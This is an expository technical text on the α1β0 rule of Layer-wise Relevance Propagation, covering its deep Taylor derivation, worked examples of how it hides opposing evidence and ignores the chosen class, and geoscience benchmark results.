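When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they chose its rules largely by intuition. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) set out to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. They compare the input with a similar one, called a root point, for which the output is zero. For a building detector, the root point could be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Each input variable's relevance is its difference from its value at the root point, multiplied by the gradient there.

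Finding a good root point for a whole network is difficult, so deep Taylor decomposition looks for one at each neuron. Take a ReLU neuron with inputs xᵢ ≥ 0 and a bias b ≤ 0, and let its relevance equal its activation:

R = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b)

Starting from the actual inputs, one moves in some search direction v until the neuron's output reaches zero. The root point is x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − tvᵢ, where t = R / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ is the distance travelled. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so each input's relevance is simply its weight times its change:

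Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = ( vᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ ) R

For α1β0, the search direction is vᵢ = xᵢ for inputs with positive weights and vᵢ = 0 for all others. In other words, one turns down the inputs that excite the neuron, all by the same percentage, and leaves the inhibiting ones alone. This always reaches a root, because without any excitation the sum cannot be positive. Inserting this direction into the formula gives the α1β0 rule:

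Rᵢ = ( xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ⁺ ) R

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, all equal to 1, with weights of 3, 2 and −1, so its output is 4. Lowering the first two inputs to 0.2 brings the output to 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. Each of these inputs has dropped by 0.8, so their relevances are 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The third input gets no relevance because it has not changed.

Other search directions lead to other rules, as Montavon and colleagues show in their supplement:

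| Search direction | Root point | Relevances | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn down the exciting inputs | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 2.4, 1.6, 0 | α1β0 |
| Turn down all inputs | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, −1 | LRP-0 |
| Go to the nearest root | 0.14, 0.43, 1.29 | 2.57, 1.14, 0.29 | Squared weights |

All three root points consist of non-negative values, which the layer below could in principle produce. LRP-0 fails a different requirement, consistency, which Montavon and colleagues use as their test of correctness. They call a heatmap consistent if it conserves relevance and contains no negative values, and they acknowledge that the second condition amounts to assuming that the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence". Because the derivation assumes there is no negative relevance, it cannot show that negative contributions are unimportant.

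Repeating the step in lower layers requires assuming that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) argue in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that this holds approximately under α1β0, because the constant depends only very weakly on the neuron's own activation. The original version of the derivation, which needs no extra training, requires α1β0 in every layer except the first, so it does not cover a composite strategy that uses LRP-0 near the output. It also requires biases to be zero or negative, so for ordinary trained networks Montavon and colleagues treated positive biases as additional neurons that receive relevance.

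### The objection that root points are too free

Other researchers have cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory after earlier work had found that α1β0 heatmaps can converge to a single pattern, whichever class the user asks about. They conclude, with a proof, that the theory is under-constrained.

If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. If the root point is zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy quantity that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

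If the root points move with the input, as they do for α1β0, the relevance in the layers below also depends on how fast they move. This is because each step down differentiates the relevance computed above, which already contains a root point. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can produce any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with the Shapley value, which is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four particular axioms.

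They also question whether the root points are valid. The Taylor formula is exact for a ReLU network only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They built a small random network with three layers and computed root points for 1,000 inputs. Under every rule they tried, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay outside its region. The network was tiny and untrained, but a single counterexample shows that the procedure does not guarantee valid root points. They expect deeper networks to do worse because these have more regions.

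The deep Taylor theory describes α1β0 without giving a reason to prefer it to rules with other root points. Montavon and colleagues never claimed that their method was unique. Their 2015 paper points out that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would also produce a consistent heatmap. They accepted that a list of required properties cannot single out one method and that the choice of algorithm has to settle the rest. Alexander Binder, who co-wrote the deep Taylor paper, is also the first author of the 2025 paper on averaged heatmaps, which describes the theoretical basis of LRP's properties as "insufficiently understood".

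### When only supporting evidence matters

For some questions, it is reasonable to assume that there is no contradictory evidence. Montavon and colleagues considered an output that is never negative and measures how much of an object is present. One of their networks took two handwritten digits side by side as input and was trained to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. A user who asks where that digit is has little use for negative relevance. A doctor may likewise want to see only the evidence for a disease, and the researchers in one study of Alzheimer's disease argued for β = 0.

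The logits of an ordinary classifier are different because they can be negative and the classes compete. Even if a user wants only the supporting evidence, α1β0 can omit some of it. In the small two-input network from the introduction to LRP, α1β0 omits the support that x₂ gives the logit by reducing neuron B's activation. This makes x₂ look less important than x₁, although LRP-0 ranks x₂ higher.

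Researchers who want to see only positive evidence can hide negative relevance in the finished heatmap without removing negative contributions at every neuron. Keeping the signs until the end preserves support that works through inhibition, but it also brings back the noise. The α2β1 rule is a partial alternative. Samek and colleagues recommend it for showing contradicting evidence, though they add that no single LRP rule suits every model and dataset.

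### No parameter and no stabiliser

α1β0 is also easy to use. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues noted that users of the αβ-rule and the ε-rule typically chose the parameters that gave heatmaps of the desired quality, and that the best values differed from case to case. α2β1 heatmaps, for example, tended to be too sparse on GoogleNet and contained a lot of negative relevance on handwritten digits. Their own method, which used α1β0 in most layers, gave similar-looking heatmaps throughout. They acknowledged that the older rules had advantages too, such as assigning very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image.

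Under the conditions of the derivation, α1β0 doesn't need a small constant to keep its denominators away from zero. Every active neuron then has at least one positive contribution, and no share can exceed the relevance being divided, even when the sum of the positive contributions is tiny. Newer networks can break these conditions, as the lost relevance on ConvNeXt-Tiny showed.

Having no parameter to tune is an advantage when no correct heatmap is known. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that, without ground truth, users have no objective basis for tuning the settings of two other attribution methods. Two people who apply α1β0 in every layer of the same network should get the same heatmap, and neither can adjust β until the result looks right. But LRP-0 has no parameter either, and for a ReLU network it needs no stabiliser when computed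 as gradient times input. The lack of a parameter is therefore a reason to prefer α1β0 to the adjustable rules, but not to LRP-0.

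## How removing negative contributions hides evidence against a prediction

In a network with several layers, α1β0 can give positive relevance to an input that lowers the output overall. People who look at the heatmap will probably assume that coloured areas support the prediction and blank areas oppose it or don't matter, so they can mistake this input for evidence in favour of the prediction. Their assumption is correct for a single active neuron, where α1β0 gives every inhibiting input a relevance of zero.

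### How opposition turns into support

Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and no biases. Neuron A computes x₁ + 3x₂ = 4, neuron B computes 2x₁ = 2, and the output is A − B = 2. The input x₁ raises the output by 1 through A and lowers it by 2 through B, so its net effect is to lower the output by 1. Setting x₁ to 0 reduces A to 3 and B to 0, which raises the output from 2 to 3.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ |
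|---|---|---|
| Fall in the output when the input is deleted | −1 | 3 |
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 |
| α1β0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

LRP-0 gives A a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of −2. A passes 1 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, and B passes −2 to x₁, so x₁ ends up with −1. α1β0 gives B nothing, because B's contribution to the output is negative. A receives the full relevance of 2 and divides it in the same 1 to 3 ratio, passing 0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂. The rule removes the path through B, where x₁ lowers the output, and keeps the path through A, where x₁ raises it, so the heatmap shows x₁ in red, as support.

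Deletion, the Shapley value and LRP-0 all give −1 and 3 here. Only α1β0 gives x₁ a positive score, and a different but equally reasonable definition of contribution cannot explain this. With a large enough β, the αβ-rule also gives x₁ a negative score.

α1β0 also ignores how strong the missing route is. If B computed 3x₁ instead of 2x₁, the output would be 1 and x₁ would have an LRP-0 relevance of −2, twice as much opposition as before. The α1β0 scores would be 0.25 and 0.75. After the usual rescaling of colours, this heatmap would look the same as the one for the original network.

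Removing B's negative contribution also changes the score of x₂, although x₂ has no connection to B. Relevance must still sum to the output, which B lowers by 2, so A receives a relevance of 2 instead of 4. This halves the score of x₂ from 3 to 1.5.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for single layers in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They split a neuron's output into the effects of individual inputs and the extra effects of inputs acting together. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 3 and two inputs that each contribute −2. Either input alone lowers the activation by 2, but together they lower it by 3 instead of 4, because a ReLU's output cannot go below zero. The difference of +1 is an interaction between the two inhibiting inputs. α1β0 gives these inputs no relevance and assigns their interaction to whichever inputs excite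 the neuron. This violates the principle, proposed by Deng and colleagues for faithful attribution, that an interaction should count only towards the inputs that take part in it.

### Why depth makes the problem worse

For non-negative inputs, a single neuron could compute the same function as the two-input network, because A − B equals 3x₂ − x₁. At that neuron, α1β0 gives x₂ a relevance of 2 and x₁ a relevance of 0, so the opposing input is blank, as a user would expect. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different α1β0 heatmaps, one that leaves x₁ blank and one that shows it as support.

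Blank inputs become rare as the number of neurons grows. An input receives α1β0 relevance if at least one route from it to the output consists entirely of positive contributions. Suppose a network has one hidden layer with 50 active neurons, its inputs are positive, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that an input has no all-positive route is then 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million. Trained weights are not random in this way, but the calculation shows how easily an input that opposes the prediction can receive some positive relevance.

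### Support that works by suppressing a rival

α1β0 can also miss support, as it did in the network from the introduction to LRP, where x₂ helps the logit by holding down neuron B. In a dog classifier, a neuron like B might respond to cats, and a long muzzle might keep its activation low. The muzzle's effect is a double negative: it inhibits an inhibitor and so raises the score for "dog".

This effect appears if we add a third input to the example, x₃ = 1, that inhibits B. Suppose B now computes 3x₁ − x₃, which equals 2, so the output is still 2. Deleting x₃ raises B to 3 and lowers the output to 1.

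| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the output when the input is deleted | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| LRP-0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| α1β0 in both layers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| LRP-0 at the output, α1β0 below | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Deletion and LRP-0 agree on the sign of every input's effect. They differ on the size of x₁'s effect because B cannot fall below zero when x₁ is removed. α1β0 gives positive relevance to x₁, which opposes the output, and none to x₃, which supports it. Using LRP-0 at the output makes x₁'s relevance negative again, but x₃ receives none because α1β0 still discards x₃'s negative contribution to B.

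Such omissions matter when researchers use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, which are features that correlate with a class in the training data but are unreliable elsewhere. For example, if the COVID-19 chest X-rays come from one hospital and the healthy ones from another, a network can learn to recognise the hospital from marks in the background. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, train classifiers with a penalty on any relevance LRP assigns to the background. They argue that penalising α1β0 relevance alone can be insufficient, because negative evidence in the background may also cause shortcut learning.

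They also point out that a background mark can decide a prediction by lowering only the logits of the losing classes. The heatmap for the winning logit may then show nothing on the mark, whichever LRP rule is used. One of their remedies is to explain a quantity that depends on all the logits, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability of the class. With two classes, this equals the difference between their logits, z₁ − z₂. A mark that lowers z₂ raises the difference, so LRP-0 can show it as support for the first class. If z₂ is positive, it contributes negatively to the difference, so α1β0 discards it at the subtraction and the mark disappears from the heatmap again.

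α1β0 does have one advantage for this purpose. If a user propagates relevance from all logits at once, positive relevance from one logit can cancel negative relevance from another, and a background that strongly affects both may look harmless. Positive logits cannot cancel each other in this way under α1β0. Bassi and colleagues therefore propose another version of their method that penalises two heatmaps per image, one from α1β0 and one from the ε-rule, which keeps the negative evidence.

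### A climate task with a known answer

Small examples show that these errors are possible, but measuring how often they occur in trained networks requires a task where the correct score of every input is known. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) introduces such a task, which resembles predicting a region's climate from sea surface temperatures around the world.

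They generated a million artificial temperature maps, each with 458 grid cells, using the correlations between cells in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of 458 separate functions, one per cell:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function consists of straight segments with different slopes and equals zero when the cell is at its average temperature. A cell's true contribution, relative to average temperature, is the value of its function. Because the cells do not interact, deletion and the Shapley value both give this value, which removes the ambiguity that makes ordinary networks hard to check.

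Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a fully connected ReLU network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the remaining 100,000, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output. This accuracy matters because the known answer comes from the formula, which the network only approximates, so a heatmap could describe the network perfectly and still differ a little from the known answer.

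LRP-0 heatmaps had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions, about the same as deleting single cells. α1β0 did worse in two ways. In one test map with a positive prediction, the Atlantic as a whole lowered the output, but α1β0 showed all of it as raising the output. In another map with a negative prediction, α1β0 gave no cell a positive score.

On a linear model, by contrast, α1β0 highlighted only the cells with positive contributions. The paper suggests that positive and negative contributions are more likely to mix as models grow more complex. This fits the two-input example, where adding a layer made a blank input appear to support the prediction.

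### What a comparison without signs conceals

Since α1β0 heatmaps contain only one sign, Mamalakis and colleagues compared them with the absolute values of the true contributions. For the map with the Atlantic error, α1β0 had a correlation of about 0.58 with these absolute values, while LRP-0 had a correlation of about 0.82 with the signed values. The α1β0 test was easier because it ignored sign, so the red Atlantic counted as correct even though the Atlantic's large effect was in the opposite direction.

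In the two-input example, the true contributions have absolute values of 1 and 3, and the α1β0 scores are half of these. α1β0 would therefore get a perfect result on a test against absolute values, even though it shows x₁ as supporting the prediction when x₁ opposes it.

The researchers also tested the usual reading of α1β0 heatmaps as maps of supporting evidence. They set all negative contributions in the known answer to zero and correlated the heatmaps with what remained. If α1β0 showed only support, its heatmaps should have matched this version best. Across the test maps, they matched the absolute values of the known answer better. For this network, an α1β0 heatmap was closer to a map of what affected the output in either direction than to a map of what raised it.

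The α1β0 rule was also not especially good at showing which cells mattered. It scored systematically lower than LRP-0 even when the comparison used absolute values and the sign of the correlation was reversed for maps with negative predictions. The researchers think this is most likely because the rule ignores negative contributions and so gets the size of each cell's effect wrong.

### Squares, circles and a composite strategy

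The same group tested signed scores directly on a convolutional network in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). They drew square and circular frames on a blank background of 65 by 65 pixels and trained the network to classify which shape covered more pixels. The network had three convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, and then three fully connected layers. After training on 450,000 images, it classified more than 99% of the 50,000 test images correctly.

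The known answer follows from the task. For the class "more square", each pixel of a square frame contributes +1, each pixel of a circular frame contributes −1, and the background contributes 0. The signs are reversed for the class "more circular". The table gives the approximate correlations the researchers report for a few example images.

| Method | Correlation with the signed answer |
|---|---|
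| α1β0 in every layer (identical to deep Taylor decomposition here) | 0.1–0.2 |
| PatternAttribution, which estimates the relevant signal from training data | 0.4 |
| LRP-0 (identical to gradient times input here) | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, α1β0 in convolutional layers, flat rule at the bottom | 0.7 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, α1β0 in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |

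They also calculated correlations for many other images. They did not publish those values, but they report that the composite strategy without the flat rule again ranked first and α1β0 last.

α1β0 had no trouble finding the frames. It gave positive relevance to squares and circles alike and none to the background. One image contained 270 square pixels and 180 circular ones. A heatmap that marked exactly those 450 pixels with the same positive score would have a correlation of 0.19 with the signed answer. For another image, with 342 circular and 255 square pixels, the figure would be 0.14. These values are in the range that α1β0 achieved, so its low scores could be due almost entirely to wrong signs. Compared with absolute values, as in the 2021 study, the same uniform heatmap would have a perfect correlation of 1.

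The composite strategy did much better, although it also used α1β0 in the convolutional layers. In the two-input example, using LRP-0 at the output and α1β0 below also gives the correct scores of −1 and 3, because B's negative relevance reaches x₁. The frames task suits this arrangement because the network can detect squares and circles separately in its convolutional layers and weigh them against each other near the output. If the convolutional layers already weigh evidence for and against a class, the composite strategy can still lose some of that evidence, as it lost x₃.

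LRP-0 got most of the signs right, but its heatmaps were noisy. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this partly to gradient shattering, even though the network had fewer than ten layers. They also trained a network almost twice as deep to count atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) in climate simulations. Its LRP-0 heatmaps were much noisier, and they found them incomprehensible. The correct heatmaps for this task were unknown, so they could not measure which of the other heatmaps was most accurate.

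The composite strategy's high score also depends on how the images encode the background. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the background became −1 and the frames became 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the network's outputs the same. Most LRP rules, including the composite strategy without the flat rule, then marked mainly the outlines of the frames. These rules multiply each pixel's value by a weight, so a pixel with a value of 0 gets no relevance. With the flat rule in the lowest layers, the composite strategy produced the same heatmap as before.

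### Forecasts, where the sign has a physical meaning

The frames task is a classification problem, in which the network chooses between categories. In regression, a network predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or a wind speed, and users usually also want to know whether each input raises or lowers the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* examines regression using the Lorenz-63 system, which describes how three quantities, x, y and z, change over time. One of its equations gives the rate of change of x as 10(y − x), so a larger y increases the rate and a larger x decreases it.

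If y is 2 and x is 3, their effects on x's rate of change are +20 and −30, so x falls at a rate of 10. For a neuron that computed this rate, α1β0 would pass the whole −10 to y, the only input with a positive contribution. The heatmap would attribute the fall to y, which was slowing it, and give no relevance to x, which caused it.

Negative outputs are common in regression, especially when researchers measure a quantity as its deviation from the average. An α1β0 heatmap may therefore be entirely negative for about half of the forecasts. The original deep Taylor decomposition does not apply to negative outputs because it requires outputs to be positive.

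The Lorenz-63 study trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead, and compared seven attribution methods. Scores from the ε-rule and the γ-rule had a signed correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for α1β0. When the researchers ignored the signs, the correlations fell to 0.90 and 0.50, so α1β0 changed the relative sizes of the scores as well as their signs.

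The researchers made the study's α1β0 heatmaps by applying that rule in only one layer and the ε-rule in the others. If the correlations come from the same set-up, changing the rule in a single layer was enough to cause the difference. Applying α1β0 in every layer might produce a larger difference.

Because a low correlation with another attribution method does not prove that α1β0 is wrong, the study also calculated reference scores from the Lorenz equations, without using the network. The reference for LRP multiplies each quantity's current value by the forecast's sensitivity to it. The sizes of the scores from the other methods in this family correlated with the reference at 0.86 or above, while those from α1β0 correlated less well. This comparison favours methods that resemble gradient times input, because the reference uses the same formula. It still shows that α1β0 does not recover the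 balance of positive and negative effects that this formula describes.

### When the loss is harmless

The study advises against α1β0 for regression targets that can be positive or negative. It describes the rule as more suitable for outputs that are never negative, especially if the user mainly wants to know what drives extreme values. Its example is a network by Hilburn and colleagues (2020) that estimates radar reflectivity, a measure related to rainfall, from satellite images. A non-negative output prevents the whole heatmap from changing sign, but α1β0 can still show opposing inputs as support. This happens in the two-input example, where x₁ gets the wrong sign even though the output is positive.

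Removing negative contributions loses nothing if no neuron that carries relevance receives any, because α1β0 and LRP-0 then give the same scores when there are no biases. The loss is also acceptable at a single active neuron if the user only wants to know which inputs support it. In a deeper network, α1β0 reliably identifies the inputs that support the output only if each input affects the output in the same direction along all of its routes, and no input supports the output by suppressing a neuron that counts against it. Users can rarely verify this for a trained network.

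For many classification tasks, users only need to know, for example, whether a prediction depends on the animal in an image or on a copyright tag. In an α1β0 heatmap, relevance on the tag shows that the tag affects the prediction, even if the sign is wrong. A lack of relevance there is weaker evidence that the tag has no effect, because the network may still use it to suppress a rival class, as the example network uses x₃.

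## How removing negative contributions makes heatmaps ignore the predicted class

Besides hiding the sign of the evidence, α1β0 can give almost the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) computed two α1β0 heatmaps of one photograph on VGG-16, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles Spaniel". After they rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371, which is too small to see.

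The heatmaps ignore the predicted class because of the rule's arithmetic, so a better-trained network would not necessarily fix the problem. Sixt and colleagues support this with a theorem about products of matrices and experiments on three networks.

### How the starting point gets lost

α1β0 splits each neuron's relevance into fractions that are never negative. The fractions for one upper neuron form a column of numbers, and the columns for all the upper neurons, side by side, form a matrix Z⁺. Multiplying this matrix by the relevances of the upper layer gives the relevances of the lower layer. For a network with n layers, the heatmap is therefore

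R = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ v,

where v contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes. Choosing a class amounts to choosing one column of the product. If all the columns have the same proportions, every class gets the same pattern.

Multiplying small matrices shows how this happens. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first neuron always passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, and the second neuron passes on 0.4 and 0.6. Each layer then has the matrix

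Z⁺ = ( 0.7  0.4 ; 0.3  0.6 ),

with the semicolon separating the rows. The table follows one unit of relevance down from each starting neuron.

| Layers passed | Started at the first neuron | Started at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 |

After one layer, the two starting points give clearly different results. After ten layers, they agree to five decimal places.

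Sixt and colleagues explain the effect as a shrinking cone. Each column is an arrow with no negative entries, so it points into the positive quadrant. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the arrows with mixtures of the old ones, and a mixture always lies between the arrows it combines. In the table, 0.61 and 0.52 both lie between 0.7 and 0.4. The cone spanned by the arrows therefore narrows with each layer until it is a single line.

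A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column c has rank one and can be written as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c times the single number γᵀv, so v can change only the strength and the sign of the heatmap. Heatmap software usually removes differences in strength by rescaling, so only the sign can still depend on v.

The shared column c still depends on the image, because the fractions depend on the activations. An α1β0 heatmap can therefore look sensible and change from image to image while containing almost no information about the class.

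### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices whose sizes are bounded. If the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal, their product converges to a matrix of rank one.

For α1β0, a column of zeros would mean that a neuron passes on no relevance. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same row, that is, if no lower neuron excites both upper neurons. In the example, if the first upper neuron passed all its relevance to the first lower neuron, and the second upper neuron to the second lower neuron, their relevance would never mix.

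Sixt and colleagues say that fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutional layers meet them only in part, because neurons that receive input from distant patches share no inputs. If each neuron receives input from a single location, the columns converge separately at each location, and relevance does not move across the image. If the patches overlap, relevance also mixes between locations, but more slowly than in a fully connected layer.

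Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem's relevance to them depends on how fast the matrix product converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated this convergence with random matrices of the same sizes as the layers of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if it covered a single location. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns were identical up to rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

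The theorem does not apply to LRP-0 because its shares can be negative. In any network with two neurons per layer and conserved relevance, let p and q be the shares that the two upper neurons pass to the first lower neuron. Each layer multiplies the difference between the two starting points by p − q. Under α1β0, both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the difference shrinks except in the excluded case of p = 1 and q = 0, or the reverse. LRP-0 shares can be 1.5 and −0.5, which doubles the difference. But negative shares do not always increase the difference. With shares of 1.2 and 0.9, it would shrink to 0.3 of its size at each layer, as in the table.

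### Three tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested many attribution methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers that they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. They used 200 validation images for each network.

The random-logit test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a class chosen at random. The similarity measure was SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Methods that converge in the sense of the theorem, including α1β0, had SSIM values very close to 1, while the other methods had values between 0.4 and 0.8.

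The second test was a randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what the replaced layers had learned. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the α1β0 heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with one of them inverted and kept the higher similarity. The methods fell into the same two groups as before, and SSIM for the converging group stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

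Sixt and colleagues' own measure, cosine similarity convergence, randomizes the relevance and keeps the weights unchanged. The experimenter fills one layer with random relevance values and propagates them downwards, then repeats this with a second set. The cosine similarity of the two results measures how closely their directions match, and it equals 1 if they differ only in magnitude. Sixt and colleagues followed 1,000 such paths on each network, using five random vectors per image.

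| Method | Did random starting points end up alike? |
|---|---|
| α1β0 | Yes, among the fastest; median above 0.999999 even on the small network |
| α2β1 | Yes, to at least 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

The result for α2β1 is empirical, since the theorem does not cover matrices with negative entries, which this rule produces. It matters to users who switch from α1β0 to α2β1 to get negative relevance back, because a heatmap can show both positive and negative relevance and still depend very little on the class. The setting with β = 4 kept more of the difference on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy. Sixt and colleagues had included it because their simulated matrices still converged when the weight on the negative part was below 4.

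Two classes could get different heatmaps even when the cosine similarity is high. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the similarity separately at each location, so a high value shows only that the mixture of features there no longer depends on the starting point. The amount of relevance at each location could still differ between classes. The random-logit test compares whole heatmaps, so it gives more direct evidence that α1β0 ignores the class.

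### Why DeepLIFT keeps the class

DeepLIFT also passes scores backwards through the network, but it explains the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the photograph. It keeps separate accounts of positive and negative relevance and lets them feed into each other. For a neuron j whose activation is above its reference value, the positive account is

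rⱼ⁺ = Σₖ ( wⱼₖ⁺ rₖ⁺ + wⱼₖ⁻ rₖ⁻ ),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative weights. The last term multiplies a negative weight by negative relevance, so it is positive. This is how inhibiting a neuron that counts against the class becomes support for it, a route that α1β0 removes.

To check that this exchange was what prevented convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it by propagating positive relevance only along positive weights and negative relevance only along negative weights. Positive relevance is then propagated by a product of non-negative matrices, as in α1β0. Negative relevance behaves the same way, because the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries. The altered version converged, as they had predicted, and was among the fastest to do so. In the lowest layers of ResNet-50, numerical errors made its similarity drop to 0, so the measurement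 is unusable there.

Tracking positive and negative relevance separately is therefore not enough to prevent convergence, because the altered version does this too. Letting relevance change sign is not always enough either. α2β1 converges even though it also turns negative relevance positive when that relevance passes through a negative contribution. This may be because, at neurons with contributions of both signs, α2β1 makes the positive part twice the size of the negative part, regardless of how strong the inhibition was.

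### Three proposed remedies

Other researchers had noticed the lack of class sensitivity before 2020, and some reported that their changes to LRP made heatmaps more class-sensitive. Sixt and colleagues argue that three of these changes do not prevent the convergence.

Using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers postpones the problem. The relevance leaving the fully connected layers depends on the class, but convergence begins as soon as the αβ-rule is applied. Suppose that LRP-0 assigns relevances of 3 and −1 to the two-neuron layers above for one class, and −1 and 3 for another. After three layers of α1β0, the relevances are 1.193 and 0.807 for one class and 1.085 and 0.915 for the other, so the two patterns are nearly the same.

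On VGG-16, this happens mostly within each location, so the composite can still make one part of the image stronger and another weaker. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the weights changed the composite's heatmaps, but it seemed only to rescale the underlying image structure by different amounts in different places. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, such a heatmap could move from one animal to the other, but it could not show different details of the same animal for different classes.

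Even this coarse change is more limited in ResNet-50. The network has a single fully connected layer, which receives an average over all locations, so the backward pass starts with the same gradient vector at each location. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, so a few overlapping 3 by 3 patches are enough to mix relevance across the whole grid. The composite did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which shows that its benefit for class sensitivity depends on the architecture. Sarpong and Commey describe composites as empirically more faithful than any single rule, and this may still be true on average.

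Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, computes an α1β0 heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, scales each to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive values. This removes the pattern that the heatmaps share. Sixt and colleagues object that the heatmaps have still converged, so the subtraction leaves only a small difference. In the two-neuron example, with one neuron representing each class, the difference is 0.027 after three layers and 0.000006 after ten. Rescaling the colours would make both differences look equally strong.

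Contrastive excitation backpropagation (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does the subtraction earlier. Excitation backpropagation uses the same rule as α1β0, and the contrastive version changes only the final fully connected layer. There it calculates a second set of shares with the signs of the weights reversed, and subtracts them from the normal shares. If the contributions to the logit are 3, 2 and −1, the normal shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the reversed weights give 0, 0 and 1. The differences are 0.6, 0.4 and −1, so the neuron with the negative contribution now has negative relevance. The differences sum to zero, so they no longer divide up the logit.

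Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the heatmap more sensitive to the class, but they object that the layers below still use the converging rule. If the network had more fully connected layers, its heatmaps would become insensitive to the class again. Both contrastive methods may be useful for telling two classes apart in a particular network, but their results depend on how much of the difference remains after the lower layers.

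### The dispute over randomization tests

Some of the evidence against α1β0 comes from randomization tests, and several of LRP's developers have questioned how reliable these tests are. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) report that two kinds of test contradict each other. Several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, did badly when the experimenters randomized the networks' weights from the top layer down. The same methods clearly beat the gradient and gradient times input when the experimenters covered the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. According to the paper's 2022 preprint, the experimenters used 1,000 photographs and three networks, and replaced the 30 top-ranked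 regions of each photograph with blurred copies.

Their first explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is close to zero too. A method that drew random dots would therefore appear to respond perfectly to the randomized weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods gain an undeserved advantage.

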